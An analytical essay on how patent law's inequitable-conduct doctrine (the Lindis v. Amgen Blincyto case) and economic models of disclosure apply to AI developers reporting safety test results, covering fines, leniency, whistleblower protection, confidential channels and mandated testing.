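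Lindis sued Amgen over the leukemia drug Blincyto, and a jury awarded Lindis $50.3 million in December 2024, according to Fierce Pharma's *Amgen skirts $50M payout in Blincyto patent litigation tiff with Lindis*. Eight months later, Williams (2025), in *Lindis Biotech, GmbH v. Amgen Inc*, ruled that both patents in the case were unenforceable.

The judge reached different conclusions about the three documents that Lindhofer had withheld:

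| Withheld document | Would the examiner have refused the patents? | Did Lindhofer mean to deceive? |
|---|---|---|
| Trion's report | Yes | Yes. He had commissioned it as the more reliable test. |
| European Medicines Agency's report | Yes | Yes. He knew it used Trion's data and had found it useful elsewhere. |
| A 2001 study of steroids given with another antibody | Yes | Not proven. He could have thought it added nothing to a paper he had disclosed. |

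Lindhofer knew about all three documents and deliberately left them out, but under the intent test a plausible innocent explanation was enough to clear him on the last. Williams also rejected Amgen's claim of egregious misconduct, because nobody had falsified any data.

Lindis argued that its method must work, since Amgen used it. Williams replied that the test was what the examiner would have done at the time. The jury had also upheld the patents, but invalidating a patent in court requires stronger evidence than showing that an examiner would have refused it. Kass (2026) reports in *Lindis Decries Erasing $50M Verdict Over Inequitable Conduct* that Lindis has appealed. It may have grounds, because Williams gave some weight to its lack of a credible explanation, which under *Therasense* doesn't prove deceit by itself. But the evidence about Trion's report seems strong without it, because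 it is hard to see why someone would order a better experiment and then honestly consider the result irrelevant.

An AI developer could easily do something similar. Suppose a quick test shows that a filter stops 99.2 percent of dangerous requests, and a careful repeat shows 92 percent. The developer reports 92 percent to the EU's AI Office but puts 99.2 percent in its system card. Amgen had $50 million at stake, so it had reason to search Lindis's files for a contradiction of this kind, and it had the power to demand them. A developer's rivals usually lack both that incentive and the power to demand the developer's files.

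Abbott and Lindis were both caught because they, or companies they worked with, had told a European agency something that contradicted their account. Regulators could look for such contradictions with little effort by comparing the reports a developer sends to each of them, if the law let them share confidential files.

### When silence pays

Leaving ethics aside, a developer with a bad result will report it if

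cost of reporting < chance of discovery × penalty

With a 10 percent chance of discovery and a $1 million fine, a developer expects to save money by keeping quiet if reporting would cost more than $100,000. That threshold rises to about $111,000 if discovery would also bring the same commercial losses as an honest report.

The same reasoning explains why patent law cancels the whole patent. Suppose a document would defeat one claim worth $10 million, and the patent's other claims are sound and worth $40 million.

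| | Value if nobody finds out | Value if somebody does | Average, with a 10% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the document | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Hide it; court cancels only the bad claim | $50 million | $40 million | $49 million |
| Hide it; court cancels the whole patent | $50 million | $0 | $45 million |

If courts canceled only the bad claim, applicants would always do better to hide the document, since at worst they would end up where honesty would have left them. Canceling the whole patent makes honesty the better choice once the chance of discovery exceeds 20 percent. Legal fees and damage to other patents would lower that threshold somewhat.

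AI laws mostly rely on fines. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Law | Largest fine | Threshold with a 10% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
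| California | $1 million | $100,000 |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 |
| EU, developer with $10 billion in revenue | $300 million | $30 million |

These are upper limits, and they apply only if the omission breaks the law. In California and New York, it is often unclear whether an omission does. The state fines are small for the companies concerned. A "large" developer has annual revenue above $500 million, or roughly $1.4 million a day or more. A $1 million fine is therefore less than one day's revenue, and a $3 million fine is about two days' revenue for the smallest of these companies.

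Reporting a serious problem can easily cost more than that. Suppose a new model would add 10 percent to the revenue of the smallest such developer, and fixing the problem would delay the release by two weeks. The delay would cost about $1.9 million in sales, unless customers bought later instead. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $19 million for reporting to be cheaper than staying silent. If the fine were $1 million, staying silent would be cheaper even if discovery were certain.

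Fines can't be the only incentive to disclose, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all admitted embarrassing incidents in 2026, and nobody has shown that the threat of a fine made them do it. A developer caught hiding a danger may lose customers, staff and governments' trust, and may be sued if the danger hurts someone. If those losses came to $50 million, the threshold in the first example would rise from $100,000 to $5.1 million. After the Hugging Face breach, companies also had reason to think that outsiders were more likely to find the next incident.

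### Why silence doesn't always give bad news away

In theory, customers could force developers to be candid even without fines. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) explain why sellers who can prove their quality should end up revealing it.

Imagine five developers whose filters miss 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent of dangerous requests. If all five keep quiet, customers assume the average, 3 percent. The developers at 1 and 2 percent do better by publishing. Customers then assume that the remaining three average 4 percent, so the one at 3 percent publishes too. The last two average 4.5 percent, so the one at 4 percent publishes. Only the worst developer is left, and customers can infer from its silence that its filter misses 5 percent.

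This works only if customers know that every developer has a result. Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), considered what happens when some sellers may have nothing to disclose. Suppose there are many developers, spread evenly over the five miss rates, and half of them have never tested their filters. Developers that tested and got 1, 2 or 3 percent publish, while those that got 4 or 5 percent can stay silent because customers can't distinguish them from the untested. Customers who reason perfectly will estimate that a silent developer's filter misses about 3.4 percent, so the developers with the worst filters look much better than they are.

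Real customers are often less suspicious than that. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin had pairs of people play a game. One player knew a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other guessed the number, and the first earned more when the guess was high. Players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, but many guessers didn't lower their guesses enough when the first player said nothing. Repeated feedback made them more skeptical.

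Film studios seem to benefit from the same mistake. In *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found that films studios withheld from critics before release earned more than comparable films that critics had seen. Customers for AI models may be better informed, especially large companies that can ask a developer for missing results before they buy. But they get little of the feedback that helped the guessers in the experiment, because a missing safety result may never lead to an accident that anyone can trace to it.

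### Reasons not to test

A duty to disclose test results can discourage companies from testing. Suppose a developer thinks a new test has a 70 percent chance of a good result, which would bring in $2 million of extra business, and a 30 percent chance of a bad one, which would cost $10 million in delays if published. If the developer may withhold a bad result, running the test gains it $1.4 million on average. If it must publish every result, running the test loses it $1.6 million on average, so the developer is better off not running it.

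Matthews and Postlewaite analyzed this problem in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) and found that buyers learn less when sellers have a duty to disclose. Without the duty, skeptical buyers assume that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result, so sellers test and reveal everything. Under the duty, a seller that discloses nothing can credibly say it never tested. The argument requires very skeptical buyers, and the guessing game suggests there may not be enough of them.

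Shavell, in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), was more favorable to disclosure duties for sellers. He distinguished information that lets somebody do something useful from information that only changes who gets the better deal. Sellers who can hide bad news may spend too much on investigating their products, and a duty to disclose can correct that. However, in his analysis only the buyer and seller gain or lose from the information. An AI catastrophe could mostly harm people who never bought anything from the developer, so the price of the model gives the developer too little reason to look for that danger.

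Both arguments are reasons for caution about copying Rule 56 without also requiring some testing. Rule 56 need not require applicants to search for prior art because the examiner searches anyway, but reviewers often can't test an unreleased model themselves.

### Warnings that also inform rivals

A developer that reveals a dangerous ability also reveals that it has built something powerful. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that we can't tell from public records whether the announcement affected OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has said that it began work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere, so developers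 do react to news of each other's progress.

Ding, an economist at Renmin University of China, built a mathematical model of the dilemma. A laboratory finds solid evidence of a danger. It can warn the public, which helps defenders to protect themselves, or say nothing. A rival sees the warning and decides whether to speed up its own research. The laboratory publishes if

benefit of warning > cost of preparing it + chance that the rival speeds up × loss if it does

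The laboratories with the most powerful models are the least likely to publish a warning, because they have a lead to protect and lose more if a rival speeds up. In Ding's numerical example, publishing a warning has a benefit of 4, and the cost of preparing one is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 12. The rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings, and an advanced laboratory then loses 3 while any other laboratory loses 1. An advanced laboratory therefore publishes only if the preparation cost is below about 2.2, which happens 18 percent of the time. Other laboratories publish if it is below about 3.4, which happens 28 percent of the time.

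Rewarding laboratories for publishing leads more of them to publish, including more of the advanced ones, but the rival also speeds up after a larger share of warnings. This keeps some advanced laboratories quiet, so the chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory barely changes, at 60 percent with a moderate reward and 61 percent with a large one. Someone who looked only at which laboratories were publishing would miss the change in the rival's behavior. The accident rates in the table combine Ding's estimated changes with the example's underlying risk, which is 3.60 percent if nobody can issue warnings.

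| | Public warnings, moderate reward | Public warnings, large reward | Moderate reward, with a confidential channel added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report one | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Chance of an accident | 3.58% | 3.68% | 3.44% |

With the large reward, warnings do more harm than good. The confidential channel works much better, even though Ding assumes that a private report protects people less than a public one. Advanced laboratories can report privately if the rival reacts too strongly to public warnings. If they all did, public warnings would come only from laboratories that weren't ahead, and the rival would have no reason to react. The rival therefore speeds up only rarely, and some advanced laboratories keep publishing. The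 chance that a public warning comes from an advanced laboratory is 60 percent, the same as without the confidential channel.

Ding also proves that if a laboratory gets no outside reward and warns only to avoid an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk, because the laboratory wouldn't otherwise accept the drawbacks of warning. But the proof fails if the rival's haste mainly endangers outsiders whose losses the laboratory doesn't bear.

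The numbers are invented, and even the best arrangement in the table lowers the accident rate by only about a twentieth. The model also assumes that a warning reveals nothing directly about a laboratory's progress and that confidential reports never leak. But system cards contain many test scores, from which rivals can learn far more about progress than from a warning. The argument is more relevant to AI models that a company uses only internally, where a warning might be the first sign that the model exists. It supports letting developers report on such models privately to a regulator and giving them as much credit as they would get for a public report.

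### Lower penalties for owning up

Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) showed how a regulator can get offenders to confess without making the offense more attractive. The regulator sets the fine for confessing just below the expected fine for staying silent. If silent offenders face a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine, their expected fine is $100,000, so the fine for confessing would be about $99,000. Offenders do slightly better by confessing, but the fine is close enough to the expected one that the deterrent is about as strong as before. The regulator also saves the cost of finding those who confess.

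Leniency won't persuade AI developers to confess if the fine is small compared with the commercial cost of doing so. The developer facing a $1.9 million delay would keep quiet even if the state waived the whole fine. Leniency also gives developers no reason to disclose a bad result that broke no law, since there is no penalty to reduce.

Evidence from pollution control supports the view that leniency needs a credible threat behind it. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that companies were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance.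 Better-run companies may also be more willing to report, so the program may not account for all of the improvement.

Aviation offers a more generous safe harbor, meaning protection from punishment for those who meet certain conditions. American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to a program run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. If the aviation regulator separately discovers an accidental violation, it generally imposes no penalty on a pilot who reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that promptly reports an unexpected test result, but not one that knew of the danger and released the model anyway.

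A reform that Congress passed in 2011 gave patent owners a safe harbor. An owner can ask the patent office to consider information that the office should have received during the original examination. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises that acting promptly may protect the patent from a later finding of inequitable conduct. According to Patent Court, a litigation reference site, the procedure can't cure an accusation that a rival has already made in court. Without that deadline, owners would have little reason to come forward before they were caught. Coming forward is still a risk, because the office may reexamine the patent and cancel claims.

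### Employees who speak up

Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery. If ten people know about a bad result and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18 percent. If protection from retaliation raises each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to 40 percent. With a $1 million fine and no protection, a developer does better to report the result if it would gain less than about $183,000 by hiding it. Protection raises that threshold to about $401,000.

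California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The protection is limited to those employees, so it might not cover the engineer working on translation who found that the filter missed requests in a rarely spoken language.

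Protecting whistleblowers may also encourage them less than paying them does. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so money may not explain the whole gap. Most of the publicly named whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or suffered in other ways.

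Rewards would have drawbacks at an AI developer. An employee who expects a payment might let a small problem grow before reporting it, or take documents that would help attackers. Managers might respond by telling fewer people about bad results or discouraging staff from recording them. A reward tied to fines of $1 million would also be poor compensation for risking a career at a company that pays its researchers very well.

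### Required tests

The most direct way to deal with a developer that avoids testing is to tell it what to test. Current laws largely leave that to the companies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act call for risk assessments without settling how to do them. The EU's code calls for "state of the art" methods, but experts don't agree on what those are. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, but general-purpose AI models can fail in too many ways for that.

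So a required list of tests would be incomplete, and developers might train their models to pass those tests. But the list would make silence easier to interpret. Without it, a developer that publishes no result may simply not have tested. If every developer had to test its filter in 40 named languages, customers would know that one with no published result either was withholding a result or had broken the rule. The law could let developers give dangerous details only to the regulator, as long as they said publicly that they had done so.

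Since 2000, researchers running American clinical trials have increasingly had to register in advance what they will measure. Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) examined large, government-funded heart disease trials. Of those published before 2000, 17 out of 30 reported a significant benefit from the treatment, compared with 2 out of 25 published afterward. Treatments may have become harder to improve on, but researchers who had registered one main outcome also could no longer measure several and emphasize whichever had the best result.

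Registration didn't ensure that everyone published. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), checked 4,209 trials whose results were legally due. Only 41 percent had reported by the one-year deadline, and 64 percent had reported by the time of the study. The US government could have fined sponsors more than $10,000 a day for missing results, but had not yet fined any. Still, the researchers could name every trial with missing results, because the register listed them all. Nobody can make such a list for AI safety tests, since developers don't have to announce a test before they run it.
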